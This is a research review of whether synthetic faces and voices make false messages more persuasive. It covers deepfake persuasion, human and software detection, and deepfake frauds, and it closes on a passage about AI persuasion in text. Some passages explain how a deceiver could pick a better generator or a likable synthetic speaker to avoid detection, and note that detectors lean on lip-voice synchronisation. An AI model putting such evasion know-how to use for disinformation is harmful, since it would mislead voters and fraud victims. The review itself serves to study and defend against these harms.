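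Still, no experiment here measures belief in a factual claim while separating the effects of a face, a voice, a bonus for matching and a penalty for clashing. The earlier experiment by Nass and Gong is compatible with a bonus. A better test would use several degrees of mismatch instead of two. If the hypothesis is right, trust should rise as the fit improves, then level off once viewers stop noticing errors. A bonus for matching would be more plausible if trust kept rising after that point.

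### Mismatches that do little harm

A mismatched voice can be a good choice if the matching voice is worse. In 2023, Choi, Koilias and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Appearance and Voice Mismatch of Virtual Characters*. They had 21 students solve jigsaw puzzles in virtual reality beside a character that looked like either a man or a robot. Each student worked with all four combinations of appearance and voice. The human voice raised average likability from 3.0 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and ratings of how safe people felt from 2.7 to 3.6. Choi and colleagues conclude that even a robot can benefit from a human voice.

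The robot had no mouth, so viewers had no visible speech to compare with the voice. People are also used to films in which robots talk like humans. A robot with a human voice may not strike them as wrong the way a human face with a robotic voice does.

According to Choi and colleagues, Ferstl and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that it was better to make a character's voice and movement as realistic as possible, even if they then clashed with its appearance. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite the same work as evidence that a mismatch is not always harmful, and their own experiments help show when it is harmful.

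In one experiment by Du and colleagues, 180 people watched an avatar gesture while it spoke. The gestures either belonged to the speech, came from another moment in the same person's recording, or came from a computer model. The researchers blurred the faces so that viewers would focus on the body. Each viewer saw one of seven avatars, ranging from a stick figure to a photorealistic reconstruction of a real man.

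Gestures that didn't belong to the speech made the photorealistic avatar and a mannequin seem significantly eerier than matching gestures did. The study detected no such effect for the other five avatars, but with only about 26 viewers per avatar, it could have missed a small one. More generally, people found the speech harder to understand with mismatched gestures, even though both sets of gestures were recordings of a real person moving naturally.

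Viewers also noticed the mismatch more easily on the realistic avatar. When the gestures were borrowed, ratings of how well they fitted the speech fell by 2.3 standard deviations on the photorealistic avatar, compared with 1.3 on the stick figure. These results suggest that viewers hold a realistic speaker to a higher standard, so the same error may harm it more. However, they concern gestures, not faces and voices, and none of the ratings measured trust.

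### What changes as generators improve

All 80 students in Gong and Nass's first 2007 study correctly identified which faces and voices were synthetic. Choi and colleagues' 2023 experiment used a synthetic voice as its "human" voice, though it would have counted as artificial in the 2007 study. The voice came from Microsoft's text-to-speech service, and the researchers distorted it to make the robot voice.

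*The Human Takes It All* and *Robot Voices in Daily Life* both report that listeners find synthetic voices less eerie and more pleasant or likable when they sound more human. A more human-sounding voice therefore makes a speaker more appealing in itself, and may also remove a mismatch with a realistic face.

The faces have changed as much. Everyone who saw Baldi could tell it was a computer graphic, but many viewers of the faces that Wegmann and colleagues generated in 2023 were unsure whether they were real or didn't suspect they were fake, even at low resolution. Systems that generate speech and facial movement together, such as the one by Ahn and colleagues, should leave fewer mismatches for viewers to notice.

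Under the asymmetry hypothesis, better matching of voice and face can raise trust only up to a limit. Suppose the synthetic election official would have a trust rating of 5.0 if nothing seemed wrong, and pairing a robotic voice with a lifelike face lowers it to 4.4. Software that halves this penalty would raise the rating to 4.7, and software that removes it would raise the rating to 5.0. After that, only a more appealing face, a better voice or a better argument could make the official more trusted.

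Progress towards that limit may be uneven. If a new system makes half as many visible errors but each one reduces trust 1.8 times as much, because the picture is more realistic, the total loss of trust falls by only a tenth. The figure of 1.8 is roughly the ratio between the photorealistic avatar and the stick figure in Du and colleagues' ratings of fit. Nobody has shown that trust follows the same pattern, but the calculation suggests that a nearly perfect speaker could for a while arouse about as much suspicion as a cruder one.

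Removing the penalty for a mismatched face and voice still helps a deceiver. Viewers can no longer rely as much on a robotic voice or a stiff face to warn them, whether or not a perfect match is persuasive in itself. But a deceiver could always have avoided the penalty by making a phone call instead. Better matching therefore mainly removes a disadvantage of video, since the speaker can appear on screen without losing trust that the voice alone would have earned. Whether current avatars persuade better in live conversation is a separate question, because they also add a channel of communication.

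## Whether recorded video and audio persuade more than text

A video whose face and voice match perfectly avoids the drawbacks of a mismatch, but it may still persuade no better than the same words in print. Psychologists have compared spoken and written messages since the 1930s, and their results depend heavily on the speaker and the message.

### Print, audio tape and videotape

Reviewers of the early research agreed that a live speech persuades better than a voice heard through a loudspeaker or on tape, which persuades better than print. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, found the evidence for this ranking weaker than they had suggested. In a 1934 experiment by Wilke, students' attitudes moved most after a live speech and least after a printed one, but none of the average shifts was statistically reliable.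 In a 1965 experiment by McGinnies, Japanese students found a speech about the Cuban missile crisis more convincing when they read it than when they heard it.

Chaiken and Eagly (1976) gave people an easy or a difficult version of a persuasive message in writing, on audio tape or on videotape. The easy version changed opinions most on video and least in writing. The difficult version changed them most in writing and least on audio tape. In *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, Stiff and Mongeau (2016) attribute this reversal to comprehension. People understood the easy version equally well in all three forms, but they understood the difficult one best in writing because they could reread it.

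In the taped versions, the speaker's manner was either confident or not. The confident manner was slightly more persuasive, though not significantly so.

People understood the easy version equally well in every medium, so comprehension can't explain why it was more persuasive on video. Stiff and Mongeau suggest that video made people more attentive, or made a favourable speaker more noticeable. The polling-station claim is short and easy, so an operator could put it on video without making it harder to understand, and the speaker might make it more persuasive.

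### When a visible speaker helps

In a 1983 experiment, Chaiken and Eagly varied how likable the communicator was. A likable communicator was more persuasive on video than in print, and an unlikable one was less persuasive on video. Stiff and Mongeau describe similar results for trustworthiness in two earlier experiments, by Worchel and colleagues (1975) and by Andreoli and Worchel (1978). Live and video presentations drew more attention to the communicator than written ones did, and that attention made a trustworthy communicator more persuasive and an untrustworthy one less so.

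The common principle is that voice and image give the impression of the speaker more weight:

opinion change = effect of the arguments + weight × impression of the speaker

Suppose the arguments alone shift opinion by 1.0 point, and people's impression of the speaker is either +2 or −2. If that impression has a weight of 0.1 in print and 0.4 on video, the total shift with a good impression would be 1.2 points in print and 1.8 on video. With a bad impression, it would be 0.8 points in print and 0.2 on video.

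| | Print | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Likable speaker | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Unlikable speaker | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Video helps one of the two speakers a good deal and harms the other just as much, so a researcher who averaged over them would conclude that it makes no difference. This fits Stiff and Mongeau's conclusion that no form of presentation is more persuasive overall.

The table shows that the speaker's likability matters more in video. This interaction is not an agreement effect, because it can occur even if the face and voice fit no better than any other pair. It does mean that an operator who can choose a likable synthetic official should gain more from video than the average gain across real speakers.

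Which medium persuades more also depends on the type of message. Stiff and Mongeau report that Braverman (2008) found factual messages more persuasive in writing than in audio, and personal testimonials more persuasive in audio, where the voice could convey emotion.

### Genuine political videos

Wittenberg and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 7,609 Americans and 72 real clips. The first experiment used 48 professionally made political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, some political and others on subjects such as handwashing. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or saw nothing. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether the event in the clip had really happened and whether they agreed with its main claim.

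The table gives the advantage of video over the transcript, in standard deviations.

| | Political advertisements (4,266 people) | COVID-19 clips (3,343 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An advantage of 0.26 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, while an advantage of 0.08 would move them only to the 53rd. The estimates are precise enough that an effect on agreement above 0.16 standard deviations is very unlikely.

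Compared with no message, the transcript changed attitudes slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. The total effect of the videos was therefore about 0.15 and 0.25, and roughly half of it came from information that was also in the transcript.

Because face and voice already match in a genuine recording, these experiments give a rough idea of how much a good fit could contribute:

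voice + face + fit ≈ 0.1 standard deviations

Fit could account for more than the whole only if the voices or faces were otherwise putting people off.

Chaiken and Eagly's results suggest that video should help some messages and hurt others, but Wittenberg and colleagues found similar effects across messages. This may be because advertisers and popular YouTube channels tend to choose speakers who come across well, so the study included few speakers whom viewers would rather read than watch.

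The difference may also be smaller or larger outside the laboratory than in the experiments. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a real writer would produce an article rather than a transcript, and an article might be more persuasive. But participants had to look at whatever they received, while on social media a video may attract people who would scroll past the text. The video could then have a larger total effect without being more convincing to those who see it.

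#### Why belief and agreement diverge

One of the clips showed Senator Bernie Sanders arguing for free public college. Video provides better evidence than text that Sanders said this, but hardly any evidence that the policy is good, so a viewer can be certain he said it and still oppose the policy.

A simple formula shows how much of the extra belief should carry over:

extra persuasion = rise in the probability that the event happened × effect of knowing that it happened

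Suppose a video makes viewers 80% sure, rather than 70%, that Sanders made the argument. If knowing this for certain would increase their support for free college by 5 points out of 100, the video's extra credibility adds only half a point. Now suppose a video gives voters the same 10-point gain in confidence that a real official announced a new polling station. Voters who knew the announcement was real would have little reason to doubt the new address, so that knowledge might raise their belief in the move by 80 points. The extra credibility would then add 8 points.

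Wittenberg and colleagues studied genuine clips, mostly on issues where people have many other reasons for their opinions. The small effect on political attitudes may therefore understate the danger of a false announcement, which depends almost entirely on who seems to be making it. The formula is also incomplete, because an argument may move people even if they doubt that the speaker made it.

### Fabricated scandals and false news

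A fake scandal lies between these two cases, since a politician's reputation depends heavily on whether the scandal happened. Barari and colleagues worked with a professional impersonator of the American senator Elizabeth Warren to create fake scandals. In fall 2020 they placed one in a news feed resembling Facebook, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The sample for this experiment and a follow-up task was 5,724 people.

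Many participants believed the scandal on very little evidence. The journalism site Nieman Lab reported that, in an earlier version of the paper, 47% believed the deepfake and 30% believed the scandal even when they saw it in a comedy sketch that openly used an impersonator.

The results on attitudes are less clear. In the earlier version, the deepfake lowered feelings towards Warren by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no fake, and by 2.9 points compared with text, which implies that text alone lowered them by about 1.6 points. The difference between video and text narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 6 points, so the video may have done no more harm than the text, or several times as much.

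Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a clearer difference in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for the politician, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing were as damaging as deepfakes, so the harm didn't depend on AI.

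#### Prior opinions and the topic

Prior opinions could explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, note that the politician in Dan's study was fictitious. Participants could judge only by the material they were shown, whereas many participants in the Warren experiment already had a firm opinion of the senator. Barari and colleagues found that people were more likely to doubt a scandal about their own party, whatever the evidence.

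Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam also compared a political deepfake with text, in a study of 1,244 people in the Netherlands. They report in *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022) that the deepfake was no more persuasive than the written version and less credible than authentic news on the same topic. The disinformation affected credibility and opinions of the source among people who already tended to agree with its arguments. For those people, whether the message agrees with their own views may matter more than whether the face and voice agree.

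*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports a similar result for cheapfakes, which are misleading videos made with simple editing or by taking real footage out of context. In experiments with 874 and 733 people, the edited videos were no more credible than false text or still images. They could mislead people when other social media users endorsed them, but richer media did not increase their impact.

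In contrast, Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) found that people believed three false news stories more readily as videos than as text or audio. Ahmed and Chua (2023), in *Perception and deception*, add that this advantage was greater when people cared less about the topic. Such people process a story superficially and may rely on the rule of thumb that seeing is believing. Viewers of a political scandal can also draw on their party loyalty and their knowledge of the politician, so the video has less influence on what they believe.

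By this reasoning, video could help the false polling-station announcement more than it helped the Warren scandal. Most voters have no prior opinion about where a polling station is or about a local official they have never seen. But they may care a lot about getting the address right, which would make them more careful.

#### The quality of the fake

Poor quality can also hide an advantage that video would otherwise have. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate without special training to make the most convincing deepfakes possible of two Irish politicians. Their study had 443 participants and, according to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, measured false memories by asking people whether they remembered the invented event:

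| Form of the false story | Share who "remembered" the event |
|---|---|
| Text | 6% |
| Audio or video made with free tools | 14% |
| Deepfake made with a paid service | 25% |

The better fake produced more false memories, but a clearer picture or a more natural voice could explain this just as well as closer agreement between text, voice and face.

The effects on voting intentions do not follow the same order. The paid deepfake reduced people's desire to vote for one politician, Simon Harris, by 23%, and an audio-only fake reduced it by 31%. Neither kind affected voting intentions for the other politician, Mary Lou McDonald. Only 443 people were divided among several formats and two stories, so the gap between 23% and 31% is weak evidence that audio had the larger effect. The result does suggest that a deepfake can leave more false memories than text without reliably changing voting intentions.

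Ahmed and Chua come closer to isolating the effect of quality. They took an existing deepfake of Vladimir Putin mocking Americans, then distorted the picture to make a cheapfake and removed the picture to make an audio-only version. Each of 309 Americans received one version and rated how accurate its claim was and how likely they were to share it, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Audio only | Audio with distorted picture | Audio with good picture |
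|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | 2.78 | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| Willingness to share | 2.07 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

Adding the good picture raised perceived accuracy by 0.28 points and adding the distorted one appeared to lower it by 0.23, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap of 0.51 between the two pictures was significant. Whether a picture raises or lowers perceived accuracy therefore seems to depend on how good it is, and an average over good and bad fakes could show no effect.

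A poor fit between picture and sound is only one possible reason for the loss, as with the synthetic presenter that Wegmann and colleagues tested.

People were clearly more willing to share the good video than the audio, by 0.44 points, though they did not find its claim significantly more accurate. Video could therefore spread a false claim further even if each viewer were no more likely to believe it. Wittenberg and colleagues found a much smaller sharing advantage for genuine political clips, so the advantage may be unusually large for a striking video of a famous leader.

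An even smaller experiment suggests that visuals can reduce trust. In *Sounding Trustworthy* (2025), 150 participants found AI-generated political audio more trustworthy than AI-generated video or images, and less realistic material made them sceptical.

### Reputations damaged by videos that people doubt

Even a video that few people believe can damage a politician. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers et al., 2026) reports experiments with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), some participants watched a genuine speech and others watched a deepfake. In one deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. In another,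 Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, seemed to attack immigration.

Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, who had thought more highly of them to begin with. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, though they did not find it any more believable. The participants did not adopt the views in the videos. By the end of the week, the negative feelings had largely faded.

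The video could still damage Pelosi's reputation despite its low average believability, because some viewers may think there is a slight chance it is real. Suppose viewers think there is a 20% chance that she really praised the rioters, and would lower their opinion of her by 30 points if they were certain. Their opinion should then fall by about 6 points. A milder statement that they think is 60% likely to be real, and that would lower their opinion by 5 points if they were certain, should lower it by only 3.

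This would explain a puzzling result in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries. Participants found a deepfake with a plausible message much more credible than deepfakes with implausible messages, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician.

Partial belief may not be the whole explanation, because in the 2026 study fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Participants may have kept a bad feeling about a politician after rejecting the claim that caused it. But Dan found that a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced or even eliminated the damage, so such feelings do not always persist. The two studies used different politicians and allegations, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

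The 2026 experiments compared fake videos with genuine ones, so they cannot show whether the face and voice were responsible. A written report that Pelosi had praised the rioters might also have hurt her reputation among readers who doubted it.

#### A false caption and a false video

Weikmann and colleagues provide a partial comparison with text. In 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four social media posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One contained a genuine video with an accurate caption. The other three claimed that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees. They paired the same false caption with the genuine video, a re-edited video, or a deepfake with a voice imitator. The table shows how each false post compared with the accurate one, in standard deviations. The first two figures in the last row are calculated from the average ratings.

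| | False caption, genuine video | False caption, edited video | False caption, deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the post | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.63 |
| Belief that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees | +0.23 | +0.44 | +0.30 |
| Opinion of von der Leyen's integrity | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.30 |

The deepfake was the least credible post, but it was the only one that significantly harmed opinions of von der Leyen. It also raised belief in the false claim, though not significantly more than the genuine video with a false caption did. On a seven-point scale, belief averaged 3.5 after the accurate post, 3.9 after the genuine video with the false caption and 4.0 after the deepfake. Most of the increase may therefore have come from the written caption, with the fabricated face and voice adding little.

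Another experiment suggests why credibility ratings can be hard to interpret. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) showed 601 people one of three deepfakes of Pelosi and asked for their thoughts. The videos had the same background and tone of voice, and raters found them similar in quality. People who distrusted the plausible message mostly said that Pelosi was insincere. Those who saw an implausible message also said the footage didn't look authentic.

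An unbelievable claim can evidently lead viewers to find fault with a video that they would otherwise accept.

### What better generators could change

None of these comparisons with text used video generators from 2025 or 2026. The deepfakes in the 2026 reputation study date from 2021, used voice actors and had small visual glitches. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) uses clips from newer systems, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, but compares them with human-made videos rather than text. It studies how well people tell the two apart and whether they would share them.

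Weikmann and colleagues cite two studies in which high-quality deepfakes were as credible as authentic videos. A flawless fake of a political speech would then persuade about as well as a genuine clip. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the genuine clips they tested were about 0.1 standard deviations more persuasive than their transcripts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites this finding as a reason not to expect video to be much more persuasive than text.

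The effect could be larger than 0.1 for deception, because that estimate comes from real speakers making arguments about public issues. An operator can choose the most appealing synthetic speaker and invent an event that would matter a great deal if it were real. Neither advantage depends on agreement between text, voice and face. A video of a likable official announcing a new polling station could mislead more voters than a text message because people pay more attention to the official, or are more confident that the announcement is genuine.

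## Whether more channels help people detect a fake

A video of a likable official may win more trust than a text message, but it also gives viewers more to check. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) lists clues people use to spot deepfakes, such as unnatural blinking, odd pauses, lips that don't fit the words, and statements that seem out of character. Of these, a voter who gets the polling-station claim as a text message can check only whether the statement seems out of character.

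Seeing and hearing a speaker does little to help people tell whether a real person is lying. However, it helped them a good deal to recognize wholly fabricated videos in experiments with fakes made in 2023 or earlier.

### Lies told by real people

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

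| | Picture only | Sound only | Picture and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 50.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Statements judged true | 52.2% | 58.8% | 56.3% |

People who saw a speaker without sound were hardly better than chance at detecting lies. Adding a picture to the sound raised accuracy by only 1 point, and the difference was not statistically significant in experiments that compared the two directly. People who read a transcript detected lies better than people who watched a silent video, and not detectably worse than people who heard the speaker. People's limited ability to detect lies therefore seems to come mostly from the words.

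The channel had a larger effect on how often people believed the speaker. If half the statements were true, as in most of these studies, the averages imply that people believed about 62% of truths and 56% of lies when they only heard the speaker, and about 53% of truths and 52% of lies when they only saw the speaker. These estimates are rough because the two rows of the table come from partly different studies. People were less inclined to believe transcripts than full recordings, though only five comparisons tested this.

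Bond and DePaulo suggest that seeing a speaker arouses suspicion because people imagine liars as tormented, fidgeting and avoiding eye contact. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed seemed honest to 47% of people who saw them without sound, compared with 54% for speakers without that motive. Motivation made no difference to how honest they sounded. A real official who looks nervous on camera may therefore be trusted less than a synthetic one that looks calm.

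#### Replacing the speaker's face with an avatar

If the face reveals so little, hiding it should hardly affect how well people detect lies. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) tested this with 2,000 people, using prerecorded clips of speakers telling true or false stories about someone they knew. The clips appeared in a Microsoft Teams window and were of three kinds: unaltered, with retouched skin and a virtual background, or with an animated avatar in place of the speaker. The table shows the results for participants who saw all three kinds.

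| | Unaltered | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Confidence in the judgment (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Statements judged true | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Correct judgments | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |

Trust and confidence fell significantly, but the measures in the last two rows did not change significantly. The experiment could have missed a change in accuracy of 1 or 2 points. Among participants who saw only one kind of clip, avatars lowered trust much less and did not significantly affect confidence. Avatars therefore seem to lose the most trust when people can compare them with ordinary video.

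Participants paid attention to different cues when they watched avatars instead of unaltered clips. For unaltered clips, 42% said gaze had influenced them and 20% said tone of voice had. For avatars, 17% said gaze and 42% said tone of voice. Participants were no worse at detecting lies without the speaker's real gaze, which suggests that it had helped them little.

People trusted the avatars less but believed their stories about as often. So although Gong and Nass found that people trusted mismatched interviewers less, a false claim from one might have been just as believable. But the avatars told personal stories that viewers couldn't check and had little reason to doubt, and everyone could see that the avatars were artificial. A voter who notices that an apparently real official is synthetic has much more reason to disbelieve the message.

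### Fabricated speeches

Extra channels help much more when people are judging whether a speech took place. Groh and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 people, mostly using real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The table compares an experiment in which voice actors imitated the two politicians with a later one that used text-to-speech software trained on their voices.

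| Correct judgments | Voice actors (501 people) | Text-to-speech (1,006 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound alone | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

In both experiments, people did best with picture and sound together. Another 41,313 people who found the first experiment online were right on 43% of transcripts and 82 to 83% of videos with sound.

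Hearing the speech helped people less when the voice was synthetic. Audio alone raised accuracy over a transcript by 24 percentage points when actors did the voices, but by only 7 when software did. The experiments also differed in other ways: participants in the first knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one, and the fakes in the later experiment had better visuals. A separate experiment with 302 people gives a cleaner comparison because it used both kinds of voice for the same 16 fabricated speeches. Participants caught 83% of the videos with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one.

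These figures are for fakes made with software from 2023 or earlier. If newer software removes the clues in the voice and face, accuracy for video could fall towards the 57 or 58% that people achieved from the words alone.

### The fit between face and voice as a clue

Picture and sound together may also provide a clue that neither provides alone, because viewers can compare the lips with the voice. In the text-to-speech experiment, people who read a transcript got 58% right. Accuracy was 4 points higher with subtitled silent video and 7 points higher with sound alone. Adding both gains to the transcript's score gives 69%, but people who had picture and sound together got 74% right. A similar gap remains in log odds, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the extra 5 points.

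This is a rough comparison of averages, and Groh and colleagues did not vary how well the lips matched the voice. The experiment with voice actors shows no such improvement. But people do use mismatches as clues in other media. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), people generally identified social media posts as AI-generated when the text and pictures didn't match.

Detection software also seems to depend on the match between voice and face. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) tested detectors on a collection of about 380,000 fake clips, most made with methods from 2025 or 2026. The detectors did substantially worse when a fake face accompanied the speaker's real voice. Segna and colleagues infer that the detectors rely too much on synchronisation. Software that swaps a face but keeps the original speech and movements leaves little mismatch for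 them to detect.

A closer match between face and voice can therefore hide a fake from software as well as viewers, and keep viewers from losing trust in the speaker.

#### A consistent fake in one channel

Even within a single channel, real speech may help people detect a fake by giving them something to compare it with. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark any parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. When a recording mixed real and synthetic speech, listeners marked 29% of the synthetic parts and wrongly marked 11% of the real ones. They marked only 8% of the speech in fully synthetic recordings, compared with 4% in fully authentic ones.

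The 8% is a share of the audio, not the share of fakes that people noticed. As a group, listeners marked something in every fully synthetic recording. They also rated those voices lower in quality than authentic ones, so they may have sensed a difference without knowing where to mark it.

Erscoi and Kinnunen also varied the context. Some participants read that an attacker was targeting the platform, while others read that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Participants also saw pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the recordings, and about half the recordings, chosen at random, carried a label saying they came from a verified source. None of this had a significant overall effect on detection. With 47 participants, the study could have missed modest effects. People already searching for synthetic speech may also pay little attention to a label, while a voter who isn't searching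 for it might rely on the label much more.

### When a real picture supports a false voice

An extra channel can also reassure viewers rather than expose the fake. In another experiment by Groh and colleagues, 206 people judged whether a voice was really Biden's or Trump's, or a voice actor's. Some clips had only sound, and others included genuine footage of the speech.

| Share who accepted the voice as the politician's own | Sound only | With genuine footage |
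|---|---|---|
| Real voice | 76% | 84% |
| Actor's voice | 15% | 25% |

The footage made people more willing to accept both kinds of voice, by 9 or 10 points. It didn't help them tell the two apart, since overall accuracy was about 80% with or without it.

This result may be the best available guide to how a nearly flawless synthetic face would affect viewers. The genuine footage had none of the visual errors that viewers could notice in the other experiments' fabricated videos, so it could only make the voice more believable. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because Groh and colleagues did not test the same voices with footage that fitted them badly.

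### When nobody mentions fakes

Most detection experiments tell people to look for fakes, which a deceiver would not do. Groh and colleagues therefore asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech, and counted how often they said it might be fabricated.

| Share of responses that voiced suspicion | Real speech | Fabricated speech |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 5% | 7% |
| Sound alone | 9% | 13% |
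| Video with sound | 6% | 32% |

People still noticed the fabrications most often in video, but about two thirds of responses to the fabricated videos mentioned no suspicion. Some people may have had doubts they didn't write down. These figures are hard to compare with scores from tests where people choose between "real" and "fake". For example, CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* reports an estimate by the company Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. That would be far below chance in a two-choice test, but it is close to the 13% who voiced suspicion here.

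Warnings and practice help only to a degree. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged videos from two older collections of deepfakes and got 63% right in one and 60% in the other. After each answer they learned whether the video was real, but when they later judged the same videos again, they still got only 68% right in both collections. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points. In earlier research, detection software correctly identified 87.5% to 97.5% of the clips from one of these collections.

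### Why two checks can fail together

A synthetic official on video has to pass as human in both face and voice. This should make a video harder to fake than a phone message, especially if people who miss a fake face are no more likely than others to miss a fake voice.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested whether people who are good at detecting AI-generated faces are also good at detecting AI-generated voices. In the study, 172 people judged 40 photographs of faces and 40 short voice recordings, half of them AI-generated. They got 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices right. Those who did well on one task did only slightly better on the other, and the correlation of about 0.15 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

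Skill with faces and skill with voices may be more closely related than this suggests. Scores for voices varied only a little more than they would have by chance if everyone were equally good at the task. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to roughly 0.4, though that figure is very uncertain. Ivory and colleagues' results therefore show that skill with faces is a poor guide to a person's score on voices, but they don't show that the underlying abilities are separate.

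Checking both a speaker's face and voice may not improve accuracy, even if viewers judge each as accurately as Ivory and colleagues' participants did and their errors on the two are unrelated.

| | Fakes rejected | Genuine speakers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the face | 57% | 74% | 65% |
| Judge by the voice | 51% | 56% | 54% |
| Reject if either seems fake | 79% | 42% | 60% |
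| Reject only if both seem fake | 29% | 89% | 59% |

A viewer who rejects the speaker whenever either the face or the voice seems fake would catch many more fakes but also reject most genuine speakers. Both ways of combining the checks are less accurate than judging by the face alone. Even the best weighting of face and voice judgments would improve accuracy over the face alone by less than 1 percentage point, because the voice judgments were close to guessing. The calculation leaves out any clue from lip movement, since participants saw still photographs and heard the voices separately.

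Viewers who miss a fake face are also likely to miss the fake voice, because a good system tends to produce both well. Suppose viewers notice a fake face in 70% of videos from a poor system and 10% of videos from a good one, and that the same figures apply to voices. If half the videos come from each system, each check catches 40% of fakes on average. If the checks were independent, viewers would miss both the face and the voice in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of videos. But if they are independent only within each system, viewers miss both in 9% of the poor system's videos (0.3 × 0.3) and 81% of the good system's (0.9 × 0.9), or 45% overall. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates how many fakes go unnoticed. If a deceiver can choose the good system, viewers will miss 81% of its fakes.

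A viewer's tendency to assume that things are real can also make them miss a fake in both the voice and the face. Ivory and colleagues' participants tended to answer "real" in both tasks, and those who gave that answer more often for faces also gave it slightly more often for voices. They were about as confident about voices as about faces, but their confidence about voices did not predict whether they were right. A voter who feels sure that a voice is genuine has little reason to examine the face.

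### Frauds that used synthetic voices and faces

In February 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational company had paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to police, the employee was at first suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but trusted it after the call because the people on it looked and sounded familiar. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the company and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

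The case shows that adding a fabricated video call to a message can overcome the suspicion the message had aroused. It can't show that agreement between face and voice was the cause. The employee also saw several apparent colleagues, including a senior executive. A phone call in a familiar voice might also have been enough. Published cases are a biased sample, because companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

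Voice alone has been enough in other cases. Erscoi and Kinnunen cite a news report about a woman who lost $15,000 to a scam that used an AI clone of her daughter's voice. Ivory and colleagues cite the case of a political consultant who faced charges and fines over robocalls that imitated Joe Biden. Similar to the polling-station example, the calls urged New Hampshire voters not to take part in the January 2024 primary. It is unknown how many people stayed home because of the calls, so the case doesn't show whether a video would have kept more voters away.

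## Whether AI persuades better when it speaks and shows a face

The New Hampshire robocalls played the same recording to everyone. A conversational AI can answer a voter's questions and respond to doubts by text, by phone or through a talking avatar. Most research on how well such systems persuade uses text, and they are already so persuasive in text that adding a voice and a face may make little difference.

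### How persuasive AI is in text alone

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 AI models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Some read a 200-word message written by the AI instead of having a conversation with it. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.9 points more than its message did (41% more), and a conversation with GPT-4.5 by 3.6 points more (52% more). Roughly two fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

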